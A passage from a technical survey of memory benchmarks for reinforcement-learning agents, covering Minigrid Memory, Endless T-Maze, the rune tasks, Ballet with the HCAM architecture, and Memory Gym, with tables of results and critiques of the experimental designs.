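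This explains the gap between episode length and memory length in the 17 × 17 maze. Ni and colleagues estimate a memory length of 51 steps, three times the width of the maze. That is enough for an agent that starts away from the cue to walk back to it and then down the hallway to the matching object, with steps left for turning. An agent that already had the cue in view would need only about one crossing, so the estimate makes most sense if the agent sometimes has to go back. An episode lasts 1,445 steps only if the agent wanders, and even then the agent can look at the cue again before the final walk.

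An agent that goes back to the room to look at the cue again has to remember it for less time. It still has to remember the cue for the whole final walk, because it can't see the room from the far end of a long hallway.

### MiniHack Memento

MiniHack, a collection of tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack, includes *Memento*, which has the same layout as Minigrid Memory but uses a sleeping monster as the cue. The monster's type determines which branch of the fork is safe. The safe branch leads to a grid bug, a weak monster that the agent must kill to earn a reward of 1. Every other branch contains an invisible trap, which ends the episode with a reward of −1. *Memento* has three versions: a short corridor with two branches, a long one with two, and a long one with four.

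In Minigrid Memory, the agent can compare the object at the fork with the one it remembers. In Memento, it has to learn over many episodes which monster goes with which branch, then remember the monster within each episode. The four-way fork raises the amount to remember from one bit to two and lowers the success rate of guessing from 50% to 25%.

The penalty may discourage the agent from choosing at all. Guessing at a two-way fork earns 0 on average, but guessing at a four-way fork earns

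$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1) + \tfrac{3}{4}(-1) = -\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the penalty for running out of time is smaller than that, an agent that hasn't yet learned the cue does better by never reaching the end of a branch, so it gets no chance to learn which branch was right. Minigrid Memory doesn't have this problem, because a wrong choice there gives the same reward as making no choice.

### Why keeping a cue differs from replacing it

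In both of these tasks the cue stays valid until the episode ends, so an agent never needs to forget anything. In Endless T-Maze, a chain of corridors that Shchendrigin and colleagues introduced in January 2026, the agent does need to forget, because each new cue replaces the last.

The observation is three numbers. The first two are (1, 0) for "turn left" or (0, 1) for "turn right", and both become 0 after the first step in the corridor. The third is the agent's position, from 0 at the start of the corridor to 1 at the junction. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. The reward is 1 for a correct turn, −1 for a wrong turn and −0.01 for any other step. An episode counts as a success only if the agent gets through all the corridors.

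A simple calculation shows how a memory could be good at the first corridor and bad at the rest. Suppose it stores "left" as +1 and "right" as −1, adds each new cue to what it already holds, and shrinks the total by a factor $\lambda$ at every step. With a single corridor, any positive $\lambda$ works, because shrinking a number doesn't change its sign. With a long chain of corridors of length $L$, the newest cue is certain to outweigh all the older ones only if

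$$\lambda^L + \lambda^{2L} + \lambda^{3L} + \dots < 1, \quad\text{which requires}\quad \lambda^L < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

When every corridor has ten steps, the memory can meet this condition by fading slowly, with $\lambda$ just under 0.93. If the lengths vary between two and ten steps, it has to fade much faster, because a run of two-step corridors requires $\lambda^2 < \tfrac{1}{2}$. At that rate, a cue has only about 3% of its strength left after ten steps, so no single rate of forgetting is good for both short and long corridors.

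An LSTM can avoid the trade-off because its forget gate responds to what the agent observes. The gate can clear the cell when a new cue appears, then preserve the cell's contents for the rest of the corridor, however long it is.

### Which agents could replace the cue

Shchendrigin and colleagues compared an LSTM with three other memory designs and a memoryless agent. GTrXL is a transformer with gates added to stabilize training. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) stores the past as traces that fade exponentially, much like the memory in the calculation but at many rates at once. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) keeps a grid of numbers and learns how much to strengthen or weaken each one. The table gives success rates for corridors of exactly ten steps and for corridors of random length up to ten.

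| Corridor length | Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Random, up to 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Random, up to 10 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
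| Random, up to 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Random, up to 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

FFM's results are the clearest evidence that an agent can keep a cue without being able to replace it. When corridor lengths were random, FFM always succeeded with one corridor and never with three, while the LSTM's success rate barely fell between the two. When the lengths were fixed, FFM did about as well as the LSTM. We would expect this pattern from a memory that fades at a set rate.

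A failure to overwrite the first cue doesn't fully explain FFM's score of 0.00. An agent that stored the first cue and followed it at all three junctions would still succeed when the three cues agreed, which is a quarter of the time. An agent that guessed at each junction would succeed an eighth of the time. FFM must have had another problem, and the memoryless agent's scores suggest that random lengths make the corridors harder to learn in general. That agent scored the expected 0.50 in a single corridor of fixed length, but only 0.24 when the length varied.

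The difference between the LSTM and FFM on long chains of fixed corridors probably means little. The paper reports an average success rate of 0.69 for the LSTM with five corridors, with a standard error of 0.31 over ten training runs. Ten success rates between 0 and 1 with that average can't have a standard error that large. The figures would fit three runs, two of them perfect and one at 0.07, in which case a single bad run could account for the LSTM's apparent weakness.

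GTrXL did no better than guessing even with one corridor, so its failure in longer chains isn't evidence about overwriting. SHM did learn part of the task. In mazes with three or five corridors, SHM and GTrXL typically got through one corridor fewer than they needed to, which counts as a complete failure under all-or-nothing scoring.

To see whether the gates explained the LSTM's success, Shchendrigin and colleagues also trained a GRU and a simple recurrent network without gates. They tested each network on chains with more or fewer corridors than in training, and on corridors of other lengths. The ungated network did well in only a few tests, the GRU in more, and the LSTM in the most. This supports their view that a learned forget gate matters, but gates also make a recurrent network easier to train over long delays, so the ungated network may have struggled for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

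### Color-Cubes

Shchendrigin and colleagues designed Color-Cubes, their second task, to require the agent to discard some of what it knows and keep the rest, whereas in Endless T-Maze it can discard everything. The agent moves on a 5 × 5 grid with three cubes of different colours. Each episode has three phases, and in each one the agent must go to the cube of a new target colour and interact with it. The agent observes the cubes' colours and positions at the start of each phase, then has to rely on memory. At each step there is a 30% chance that a cube other than the target jumps to a new square, which triggers an update.

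In the Medium version, the update gives every cube's position and colour. In the Extreme version, it gives only positions, so the agent needs its old map to work out the colours. For example, if red was at (1, 1), blue at (2, 4) and green at (5, 3), and the update lists (1, 1), (4, 4) and (5, 3), then blue must have moved from (2, 4) to (4, 4). An agent that replaced its old map with the new observation would know where the cubes are but not their colours.

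All five agents scored zero on both versions. In the Trivial version, with one cube and one target, GTrXL, FFM and SHM succeeded every time and the LSTM about half the time. The LSTM's result suggests that it had trouble moving around the grid even with nothing to overwrite.

It is also unclear how much overwriting the Medium version requires. Under the published rules, the target cube never jumps, and each phase begins with a fresh view of all the cubes. An agent could therefore ignore every jump, remember where the target was at the start of the phase and walk there. It would have to replace that position twice in an episode. The rules don't seem to require the agent to track every jump, although the researchers write that it must. The zeros show that the task is too hard for these agents as trained, but they don't show which part causes the failure.

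### A memory with slots

In October 2026, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, described an agent built to make overwriting easier. ALER combines an LSTM with a small set of memory slots, ten in the number-based mazes. At each step it writes a vector $x_t$ to the slots according to

$$m_{t,i} = (1 - w_{t,i})\,m_{t-1,i} + w_{t,i}\,x_t,$$

where $m_{t,i}$ is the content of slot $i$ and the weights $w_{t,i}$ add up to 1 across the slots. A weight near 1 replaces the slot's content in one step, and a weight near 0 leaves it almost unchanged. A learned gate then mixes what the agent reads from the slots with the LSTM's own state.

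ALER succeeded every time in 15 of 16 Endless T-Maze settings and scored 0.82 in the other. An agent doesn't need slot memory to do well here, since S5, a recurrent design with no separate slots, scored 0.80 in the two settings with a single fixed corridor and 1.00 in all the others. The scores for the LSTM, GTrXL, FFM and SHM are the same as in January, so they don't count as a second test of those agents.

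The slots seem to help most when the corridors are longer than those in training. After training on ten corridors of ten steps, ALER succeeded every time with 30-step corridors, while the LSTM fell below 0.5 at 20 steps and to zero at 30. With 20 corridors of 50 steps, ALER scored 0.72. It still scored 0.48 when the researchers cut off what it read from the slots, so the LSTM inside ALER was evidently remembering a good deal by itself.

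### Runes that change what the cue means

Replacing a cue is the simplest kind of update, because the agent can ignore the old one. The October paper also considers updates that change the old cue, as when someone says "turn left at the park" and later adds "I meant the opposite". The agent can't follow the second instruction unless it remembers the first.

To test this, Shchendrigin and colleagues put runes into the 17 × 17 Minigrid Memory maze. A rune is a coloured floor tile in the hallway that the agent has to cross on its way to the fork. It takes effect when the agent steps on it and then disappears. There are five kinds:

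- Invert makes the other object the correct one.
- SkipNext cancels the next rune.
- ResetRules restores the original answer and clears the effects of earlier runes.
- RepeatPrev applies the last rune that took effect again.
- NoOp does nothing and serves as a distractor.

If the cue is a ball and the agent crosses Invert, it must go to the key. If it crosses SkipNext and then Invert, it must go to the ball. The objects at the fork stay where they are, so the agent can rely only on its memory of the cue and the runes.

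Some combinations require more memory than others. With Invert alone, the agent can store the current answer and flip it when it crosses the rune, so two memory states are enough. With three Inverts and a ResetRules, it needs four states because it must also remember the original cue. The combination of RepeatPrev, SkipNext and Invert requires ten states if the runes can appear in any sequence, or six if each appears at most once, as in the researchers' episodes.

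The agents saw the maze as 56 × 56 pixel colour images and trained for 30 million steps. The table gives the success rates of the LSTM agent and ALER, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the best score possible for an agent that remembers the cue but ignores the runes, always going to the matching object or always to the other one. This assumes each rune appears with probability 0.8, as in a simpler version of the task.

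| Runes | LSTM, fixed hallway | ALER, fixed hallway | LSTM, random hallway | ALER, random hallway | Ignoring the runes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| NoOp, Invert | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| SkipNext, Invert | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Three Inverts, ResetRules | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| RepeatPrev, SkipNext, Invert | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

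ALER outscored the LSTM in eight of the ten settings, but most of its scores on the three harder combinations are close to what an agent could get by ignoring the runes. The researchers tested each run every 100,000 steps on the same 100 episodes and reported the run's best result, which tends to inflate scores. ALER's 0.69 on the last combination is the best sign that it learned something about the harder rules. On this evidence, neither agent can reliably update a cue from images when the rules interact.

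The trouble may come more from handling images and navigating the maze than from memory. In Rune T-Maze, the simpler version, the agent walks a ten-step corridor and observes a few numbers, including a code for each rune it crosses. ALER and S5 both scored at least 0.99 on all five combinations in this version.

Whether the agent finds the cue may also affect its score. Without runes, in the 17 × 17 maze with a fixed hallway, ALER scored 0.50 and the LSTM 0.55, both lower than when the hallway's length varied. The scores rose to 0.69 and 0.80 when an Invert rune was added, even though the rune should make the task harder. One difference is that the rune version always starts the agent in the room with the cue and ensures that it observes the cue before reaching a rune.

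Rune T-Maze also casts doubt on the January result for transformers. GTrXL scored 1.00 there with an Invert rune, so it can carry a cue down a ten-step corridor and change it on the way. In Endless T-Maze, it had failed to carry a cue down a corridor of the same length even without a rune. For the rune tasks, the researchers searched for better training settings and trained GTrXL for six million steps instead of two million. Its earlier failure was therefore probably due to how it was trained, and doesn't show that transformers are bad at replacing what they remember.

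In a third maze, Rune Multi-Corridor, the cue indicates one of 4, 8 or 16 branches. No agent scored above 0.35 with eight or more branches, and many scored zero, which is worse than guessing. This is because a guess with eight branches earns −0.75 on average, while the penalty for running out of time is only 0.20, so an agent that hasn't learned to use the cue does best by never choosing a branch.

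## An event spread over many steps: Ballet

In Ballet, the cue is a dance that takes 16 steps, and the agent watches up to eight dances before it learns which one matters. Cues in the corridor tasks, such as signs, objects or runes, can each be read from a single observation. *Towards mental time travel* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2021) introduced Ballet along with a new memory design that stores the past in chunks and attends in detail to only a few of them.

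### An episode from start to finish

The agent stands at the centre of a square room of 9 × 9 tiles, surrounded by a wall one tile thick. Two, four or eight dancers stand around the agent, each in one of eight possible places. Each dancer has its own shape and colour, chosen from 15 shapes and 19 colours. The agent is a white square. Each tile is 9 pixels wide, and the agent receives a 99 × 99 pixel image, the size of the room with its walls, always centred on itself.

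The dancers perform one at a time. Each solo is 16 moves long, each move is to a neighbouring tile, and there is a pause of 16 or 48 steps between solos. The agent has to stay put and watch. After the last solo, it receives an instruction such as "go to the dancer who danced a square" and walks to the dancer it chooses. The reward is 1 for the right dancer and 0 for a wrong one.

With $D$ dances and pauses of $g$ steps, the agent watches for $16D + g(D-1)$ steps. The shortest ballet lasts $2 \times 16 + 16 = 48$ steps and the longest

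$$8 \times 16 + 7 \times 48 = 464.$$

An agent that picks a dancer at random succeeds 50% of the time with two dancers and 12.5% of the time with eight.

Unlike Minigrid Memory, Ballet doesn't complicate the memory test by making the agent go and find the cue. The final scene doesn't give away the answer, because all the dancers are back in their places by the time of the instruction. Each of the 13 dances that Lampinen and colleagues list ends on the tile where it began.

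### What the agent has to remember

In the clockwise "plus", the dancer steps up and back, right and back, down and back, then left and back, and does all of this twice. The anticlockwise version goes left before it goes right. The agent needs the order of the 16 images to tell the two dances apart, because both put the dancer on the same tiles the same number of times.

An agent could solve Ballet without remembering whole dances, although a conference poster by Lampinen and colleagues describes the task as requiring recall of whole sequences rather than single moments. The first three moves are enough to tell all 13 dances apart, so an agent could recognise each dance while watching it and store only its name and the dancer. It would then have just eight labels to remember. But it would have to learn to do this from a reward that arrives up to several hundred steps after the dance.

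Either way, the agent has much more to remember than in a two-exit maze. If all eight dances are different, there are about 52 million ways to assign them to the dancers, or about 26 bits of information. Identifying the right dancer out of eight takes only 3 bits, but the agent isn't told which dance to look for until after the show.

The agent also has to link each dance to a dancer. It can identify the dancer by shape and colour, or by position, because each dancer returns to its own tile. An agent could remember "plus, top left" and ignore what the dancer looked like, so Ballet could count as a test of spatial memory as well as object memory.

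### Finding one event instead of reciting them all

Some memory tasks require the agent to reproduce everything in order, such as Mortar Mayhem, a Memory Gym game in which the agent carries out a list of commands it received earlier. It can use its place in the list to find the next command. In Ballet, the instruction doesn't indicate when the dance took place, so the agent has to search its memory by content.

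The scores also mean different things. One mistake can spoil a recital, but in Ballet the agent has to answer only one question. Ballet therefore gives credit for partial memory. Suppose an agent remembers $m$ of the eight dances perfectly, with $m$ at most 7, and nothing about the rest. If the instruction names a dance it remembers, it succeeds. Otherwise it can rule out the $m$ dancers it remembers and guess among the others, so its success rate is

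$$\frac{m}{8} + \frac{8-m}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{8-m} = \frac{m+1}{8}.$$

An agent that remembers seven of the eight dances always succeeds, because it can work out the other by elimination. It therefore doesn't need to remember the first dance. Ni and colleagues put the memory length of the longest ballet at 464 steps or more, counting from the first dance. But the last 400 steps contain the other seven dances, so about 400 steps of memory, plus the time it takes to walk to the dancer, should be enough.

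### A memory that stores the past in chunks

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that an ordinary transformer struggles to recall an event in detail because the few steps that matter compete for attention with all the others in its window. Their alternative, hierarchical chunk attention memory (HCAM), divides the past into chunks, uses a summary of each chunk to pick the most relevant ones, and then attends to the individual steps within them.

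HCAM cuts the past into chunks of fixed length, which was 32 steps in the main Ballet experiments. It keeps every step of each chunk, along with a summary that is simply the average of those steps. To recall something, the network first scores each chunk by comparing its summary with the current input:

$$R = \text{softmax}(Q(x) \cdot S),$$

where $x$ is the current input after normalization, $Q$ is a learned transformation, $S$ contains the summaries, and softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The network then takes the $k$ chunks with the highest weights, applies ordinary attention inside each one, and adds up the results according to those weights:

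$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} R_i \cdot \text{Attention}(x, C_i),$$

where $C_i$ is the full content of chunk $i$.

The two versions of the plus show why the second stage matters. If the same dancer performed both, their average images would be identical, so a summary of the raw images couldn't separate them. The network would have to look inside the chunk, where the order is preserved. Each of the memory's four layers also has ordinary attention over the most recent steps. The upper layers therefore store inputs that already combine neighbouring steps, so their summaries can carry some information about order.

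Searching in two stages also reduces computation. The longest ballet fills about 15 chunks. If the network searches only one of them in detail, it makes 15 comparisons with summaries and 32 with individual steps. That is 47 in total, while full attention would need 464.

### Two dances and eight dances

Lampinen and colleagues compared HCAM with an LSTM and with gated Transformer-XL, labelled GTrXL in the Endless T-Maze results. They trained each agent on a mixture of ballets with two, four or eight dances and either length of pause. The table gives the average success rate near the end of training and the standard deviation across three runs.

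| Ballet | Steps watched | Guessing | HCAM | Gated Transformer-XL | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dances, 16-step pauses | 48 | 50% | 99.8% ± 0.3 | 96.9% ± 1.4 | 97.4% ± 1.8 |
| 8 dances, 16-step pauses | 240 | 12.5% | 98.1% ± 3.3 | 65.7% ± 13.7 | 25.2% ± 2.7 |
| 8 dances, 48-step pauses | 464 | 12.5% | 97.2% ± 2.5 | 49.2% ± 13.0 | 29.7% ± 9.4 |

All three agents mastered the shortest ballet, although the LSTM took much longer to learn it. With eight dances and short pauses, the LSTM scored as would be expected of an agent that remembers one dance and guesses the rest. By the same calculation, the transformer's score corresponds to remembering a little over four dances. These equivalents are rough because they treat the average of three quite different runs as a single agent's score.

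The number of dances seems to matter more than the length of the pauses. The LSTM's score fell by 72 percentage points when the number of dances rose from two to eight, but tripling the pauses did not lower it further. HCAM's score fell by less than one point with the longer pauses. The transformer's average fell by 16 points, but its three runs differed by nearly as much, so they are weak evidence that longer pauses lower its score.

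HCAM could also handle more dances than it had trained on. In a separate experiment, agents trained on two, four or six dances and were then tested on eight. The HCAM agents succeeded at least 90% of the time and the transformer agents did much worse, though there were only two runs of each.

### Why did the transformer forget what it could still see?

The middle row of the table is the most puzzling. The transformer chose the wrong dancer a third of the time, even though this ballet lasts only 240 steps and the transformer could look back 256 steps beyond the segment it was processing. Every dance was within its window, so this ballet tested only its short-term memory.

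The comparison is less even for the longest ballet, because HCAM stored the whole episode while the transformer's window reached back at most 320 steps. That window leaves out the first three dances unless the transformer's layers had passed information about them forward. But the window can't fully explain the transformer's 49% score here either, because an agent that remembered only the other five dances perfectly would score 75%.

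Several other explanations for HCAM's advantage over the transformer also fail. Neither network can directly improve how it encoded an early dance, because errors during training don't pass back into HCAM's stored chunks or the older part of the transformer's window. Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether the transformer was spreading its attention over too many steps, but a version that could attend only to the 16 most relevant ones did no better. HCAM still did well with 12-step chunks, when it could attend to fewer steps in total than the transformer, so its advantage didn't come from looking at more of the past.

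The 12-step chunks also test whether HCAM's results in the main experiments depended on chunks lining up with the dances. A 16-step dance and a 16-step pause add up to exactly one 32-step chunk, so the default setting could have placed each dance in its own chunk. HCAM still performed well with 12-step chunks, which cut across the dances.

The remaining explanation is that HCAM groups steps. Single images from different dances look much alike, so a network that picks out steps one by one has little information to distinguish them. HCAM gives weight to a whole stretch of time, so it retrieves neighbouring steps together. This explanation fits the failure of the 16-step transformer, but no experiment isolated grouping from the other differences between the two designs.

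Selecting a few chunks probably contributed less than the paper's description suggests. Lampinen and colleagues give $k$ as 8 in one place and 16 in another, but the 240-step ballet fills only seven or eight chunks, so HCAM could open all of them with either value. An experiment with $k = 1$ tests selection better. HCAM still learned the eight-dance ballets fairly well in that experiment, which had one run per setting. Most of the paper's supplementary experiments also used a version of HCAM with a longer window of ordinary attention than the researchers had intended, which could have reduced its need to select the right chunk. They fixed the error for the main results and found that the Ballet scores barely changed.

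### Was the transformer badly tuned?

After a reviewer asked whether a different learning rate would help the transformer, Lampinen and colleagues tried three learning rates and two levels of encouragement to explore, with two runs of each combination. Seven of the 12 transformer runs still did no better than guessing after 1.5 billion steps, even with only two dances. The best runs reached 40–50% accuracy on eight dances with short pauses and 25–35% with long pauses. Three-quarters of the HCAM runs did better on the longest ballet than any transformer run.

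This makes it unlikely that a poorly chosen learning rate explains the gap. It also shows that part of the gap comes from the transformer learning more slowly. The best transformer runs in this search were about level with the original runs at the same point in training, and the original runs went on to average 66% with short pauses. The transformer was therefore still improving after 1.5 billion steps, and its final score in the table may not be the highest it can reach.

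### How much the Ballet results can support

Lampinen and colleagues designed both HCAM and Ballet. Ballet rewards detailed recall of one stretch of time, which suits HCAM because its memory stores stretches of time. Cherepanov and colleagues complain that researchers typically test memory agents on custom environments developed alongside the agent, which hides weaknesses on other kinds of task. In HCAM's favour, Lampinen and colleagues also tested it on three tasks from other research groups, where it performed about as well as the designs those groups had built for the purpose. They also ran tests with hidden objects and newly learned words.

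The gap between HCAM and the transformer on eight dances is so large that chance is an unlikely cause, even with only three runs. Three runs are much weaker evidence for finer comparisons, such as the effect of the pauses.

A bigger qualification is that every agent in the table was also trained to reconstruct the image and instruction it had just received, which pushes the network to encode details before it is clear whether they will matter. Without this extra training, HCAM did little better than guessing on Ballet. Pleines and colleagues found a similar dependence in Memory Gym, where Transformer-XL beat a GRU on the fixed-length tasks only when it was also trained to reconstruct observations. A Ballet score therefore reflects both the memory design and the training method, and HCAM's 98% doesn't show that a reward at the end of the ballet is enough to teach an agent what to store.

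### What later researchers did with Ballet

*Spatially-Aware Transformer for Embodied Agents* (Cho, Yoon and Ahn, 2024) spreads the dancers over nine or more rooms, with one dancer in each. In this version, called Room Ballet, the network receives the images a visitor would see while wandering at random between rooms, and each dance lasts 32 images. The network then gets a picture of a dancer and has to name the dance, which reverses the question in the original. It learns from correct answers instead of rewards, so Room Ballet tests memory without the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

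In one version the visitor can leave in the middle of a dance, so the network receives each dance in fragments, separated by pieces of other dances. Cho and colleagues compared chunks of 32 consecutive steps, as in HCAM, with chunks that contain only steps from the same room. The room-based chunks gave higher accuracy, and their advantage grew as the number of rooms rose from 9 to 25. HCAM's fixed chunks may therefore have worked well in the original Ballet partly because nothing interrupts a dance there.

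Another version has a visit of 576 steps but a memory that holds only 288, so the network has to discard half of what it receives. If it always discards the oldest steps, it can't answer questions about the first half of the visit. A network that learned to choose among four discarding rules did about as well as one with the right rule built in. The original Ballet doesn't test this, since HCAM had room for the whole episode.

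Cherepanov and colleagues included Ballet in MIKASA-Base, a collection that gives existing memory tasks a common programming interface. They recommend testing one memory mechanism at a time on tasks with vector observations before moving on to image-based tasks such as Ballet. Their own experiments use the robot-arm tasks, so they don't provide Ballet scores to compare with those from 2021.

Newer tests of agents in simulated environments also have the agent watch first and get the question later. *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (2026) divides each task into an experience phase, in which the agent observes events and builds up its memory, and a request phase, in which it must respond to a user without any new information, for example by saying which cabinet contains a mug. As in Ballet, the agent must decide what to store before it knows what it will need. The experience phase is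 the same in every trial of a task, so a difference in scores can't come from one agent having seen more than another. The benchmark also measures the resources used to search the memory and produce an answer, which a Ballet score leaves out.

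## Command lists, invisible paths and tasks without an end: Memory Gym

In Ballet, the agent sees everything it needs before it moves. Only one of the three games in Memory Gym works that way. In the other two, the agent discovers much of what it must remember by moving around, so two agents in the same level may have to remember different things. Pleines and colleagues built a finite version of each game, which has a fixed goal, and an endless version, which continues until the agent fails. In every version, the agent observes an 84 × 84 pixel image.

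### A list, a path and a position

Mortar Mayhem takes place in an arena of 5 × 5 tiles. Ten commands appear on the screen one after another while the agent stands still. Each command is either to move to one of the eight neighbouring tiles or to stay put. The agent then has to carry out all ten in order. It earns 0.1 for each correct one, and its first mistake ends the episode. Ten commands with nine options each contain at most 32 bits of information, somewhat more than the 26 bits in a ballet with eight different dances.

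The agent also has to keep its place in the list, because nothing on the screen shows which command comes next. Pleines (2023), in *Memory-based Deep Reinforcement Learning in Endless Imperfect Information Games*, examined a trained transformer's attention at step 160, when the sixth command was due. The last layer gave the most weight to step 21, when that command was shown.

In Mystery Path, an invisible path crosses a 7 × 7 grid, and the agent can see only itself. If it steps off the path, a red cross appears and the agent goes back to the start. It earns 0.1 for each new tile of the path and 1 for reaching the end. It has 512 steps. To make progress, it must remember which tiles were safe and where it fell.

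Searing Spotlights begins in a lit room that goes dark within a few steps. After that, the agent can see only what roaming spotlights reveal, and each step it spends in a spotlight costs it one of five health points. It has to collect a coin, worth 0.25, and then reach an exit, worth 1. Since the agent can't see itself in the dark, it has to work out its position from its own moves. If it last saw itself at position $x_s$, and $v_i$ is how far it moved at step $i$, then its position at step $t$ is

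$$x_t = x_s + v_s + v_{s+1} + \dots + v_{t-1},$$

as long as no wall got in the way. Each observation includes the agent's latest action, but the agent has to do the adding up. One forgotten move makes every later estimate wrong until a spotlight passes over the agent again.

### Cues the agent has to find for itself

In Mortar Mayhem, every agent receives the whole command list, however badly it plays. In Mystery Path, the agent gets information about the path by falling off it, and if it forgets a fall, it is likely to repeat it. This makes memory and exploration harder to tell apart. After training, Pleines's GRU agent fell 5.65 times per episode on average and the Transformer-XL agent 4.87 times. The lower figure could reflect better memory or better guesses about where the path goes next.

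Numpad, an earlier task, has the same difficulty. In the version described in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019), a ball-shaped robot rolls over a 3 × 3 grid of tiles and has to find a hidden sequence of up to four tiles. Each correct tile lights up, but a wrong one turns all the lights off and the robot has to start the sequence again. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it gets each tile right. When it completes the sequence, the lights and rewards reset, and it can repeat the sequence for more reward until time runs out.

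*Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) varies the size of the grid. On a 2 × 2 grid with a sequence that uses every tile once, an agent that remembers all its mistakes makes at most three wrong guesses for the first tile, two for the second and one for the third, so it knows the whole sequence after at most six mistakes. An agent that remembers the correct tiles but forgets its wrong guesses can repeat the same mistake any number of times.

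The paper compared an LSTM with a gated Transformer-XL on grids of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4. The transformer did much better on all three, although its score also fell on the largest grid. The LSTM still hadn't caught up on the smallest and largest grids after twice as much training.

### How fast an agent learns and how much it can hold

Mortar Mayhem never requires an agent to remember more than ten commands. Two agents that both complete the list get the same score, even if one could have remembered thirty commands, so they can be compared only by how much training each needed. Pleines and colleagues argue that finite tasks therefore measure mostly efficiency (how quickly an agent learns) and can hide differences in effectiveness (how much it can remember and for how long).

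One way to find an agent's limit is to shrink its network until it fails, but this only reveals the smallest network that can solve one particular task. The other way is to make the task harder until the agent fails. Doing that by hand means choosing a series of levels and deciding when the agent should move up, but in a cumulative game such as "I packed my bag", the difficulty adjusts automatically and has no upper limit.

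The Memory Gym paper's argument against finite tasks is sound when several agents reach the top score, as happened in Mystery Path. But an endless score also depends on how much the agent had learned when training stopped, here after about 800 million steps, so it isn't a pure measure of capacity. In Endless Mystery Path, neither agent's score had levelled off by then. An endless score is better read as a lower bound on how much a network can remember, given how it was trained.

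### The endless rules

Endless Mortar Mayhem starts with a single command and shows a new one each time the agent completes the list. The agent must then carry out every command so far, in order, though each is shown only once. The arena has no edges, so an agent that walks off one side comes back on the other and can begin the list again from wherever it stands. As in the finite game, one mistake ends the episode.

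The score counts every command the agent carries out, including repeats. An agent that has completed every round up to a list of $n$ commands has therefore scored

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

A list of five corresponds to a score of 15, and a list of fourteen to 105.

In Endless Mystery Path, the path runs from left to right without end, and an agent that falls has to retrace it from the beginning. The image scrolls with the agent and shows the tiles it has just crossed, but never those ahead. Three things end the episode:

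- The agent takes more than 20 steps to reach the next tile.
- It falls before getting back to the furthest point it has reached.
- It falls in the same place twice.

The agent may therefore make mistakes only on unexplored ground, and may make each mistake only once. It has to remember perfectly everything behind the furthest point it has reached.

Endless Searing Spotlights has no exit. Whenever the agent collects a coin, another appears and stays visible for six frames, and the agent has 160 steps to reach it. New spotlights arrive at a steady rate. The agent starts with ten health points, and the episode ends when they run out.

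This game grows longer without requiring the agent to remember more. As Pleines points out, the agent learns exactly where it is when it collects a coin, because it knew where the coin was. It can then forget its earlier moves and track its position from there. The GRU agent's episodes lasted 691 steps on average and it collected about 24 coins, so it could correct its estimate of its position roughly every 30 steps. The score mainly measures how long the agent can repeat a short memory task without being caught. Pleines suggests removing the immediate feedback and letting new coins appear in the dark.

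### Ten commands at once

Pleines and colleagues trained a GRU and Transformer-XL on every game, with five runs for each combination, and tested them on 50 levels they hadn't trained on. For the three finite games, they measured progress as the share of commands completed, the share of the path covered, or half a point each for the coin and the exit, depending on the game. Averaged over these three games, Transformer-XL reached 99% when it was also trained to reconstruct the images it observed, but 56% without this extra training. The GRU reached 82% with it and 83% without it.

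Mortar Mayhem separated the agents most clearly. Transformer-XL with reconstruction completed all ten commands. Without reconstruction, its five runs averaged between 1.3 and 5 commands, while the GRU's runs averaged between 4.2 and 6.2. In Mystery Path, all the agents did well, and Transformer-XL needed fewer training steps but about as many hours. The GRU learned fastest in Searing Spotlights. It had failed at that game in 2023, and Pleines and colleagues first blamed the spotlights but later traced the failure to a training setting.

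Reconstruction doesn't increase the transformer's memory capacity, so a lack of capacity can't explain its weak result without reconstruction. A likelier reason is that the commands are on the screen only briefly, so few images show them, and a reward that comes much later gives the network little help in learning to recognise them. Reconstruction makes up for this, as it did in Ballet.

The network also has to learn where to look in its memory. Yue, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations*, trained transformers to imitate recorded expert play on Memory Gym's finite games. In Mortar Mayhem, an ordinary transformer succeeded 20.8% of the time on average, but some runs were nearly perfect and others scored close to zero. They added labels to the demonstrations that marked which past observation mattered for each decision, and trained one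 part of the network's attention to focus on it. The success rate rose to 99.8%. Labels on a tenth of the demonstrations worked about as well.

The labels made hardly any difference in Searing Spotlights, where the success rate rose from 62.2% to 64.2%. An agent working out its position in the dark needs all its recent moves, whereas one carrying out the sixth command needs to recall only one moment. Yue and colleagues therefore had to label every previous action as relevant, which gave the network nothing to focus on. A recurrent network can handle this problem by keeping a running total, which may be why the GRU learned this game faster.

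### The GRU's lead in the endless games

The ranking reversed in the endless games. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Endless game | What the score counts | GRU | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar Mayhem | Commands carried out | 115 | 17 |
| Mystery Path | Path tiles reached | 26 | 20 |
| Searing Spotlights | Coins collected | 23.9 | 6.7 |

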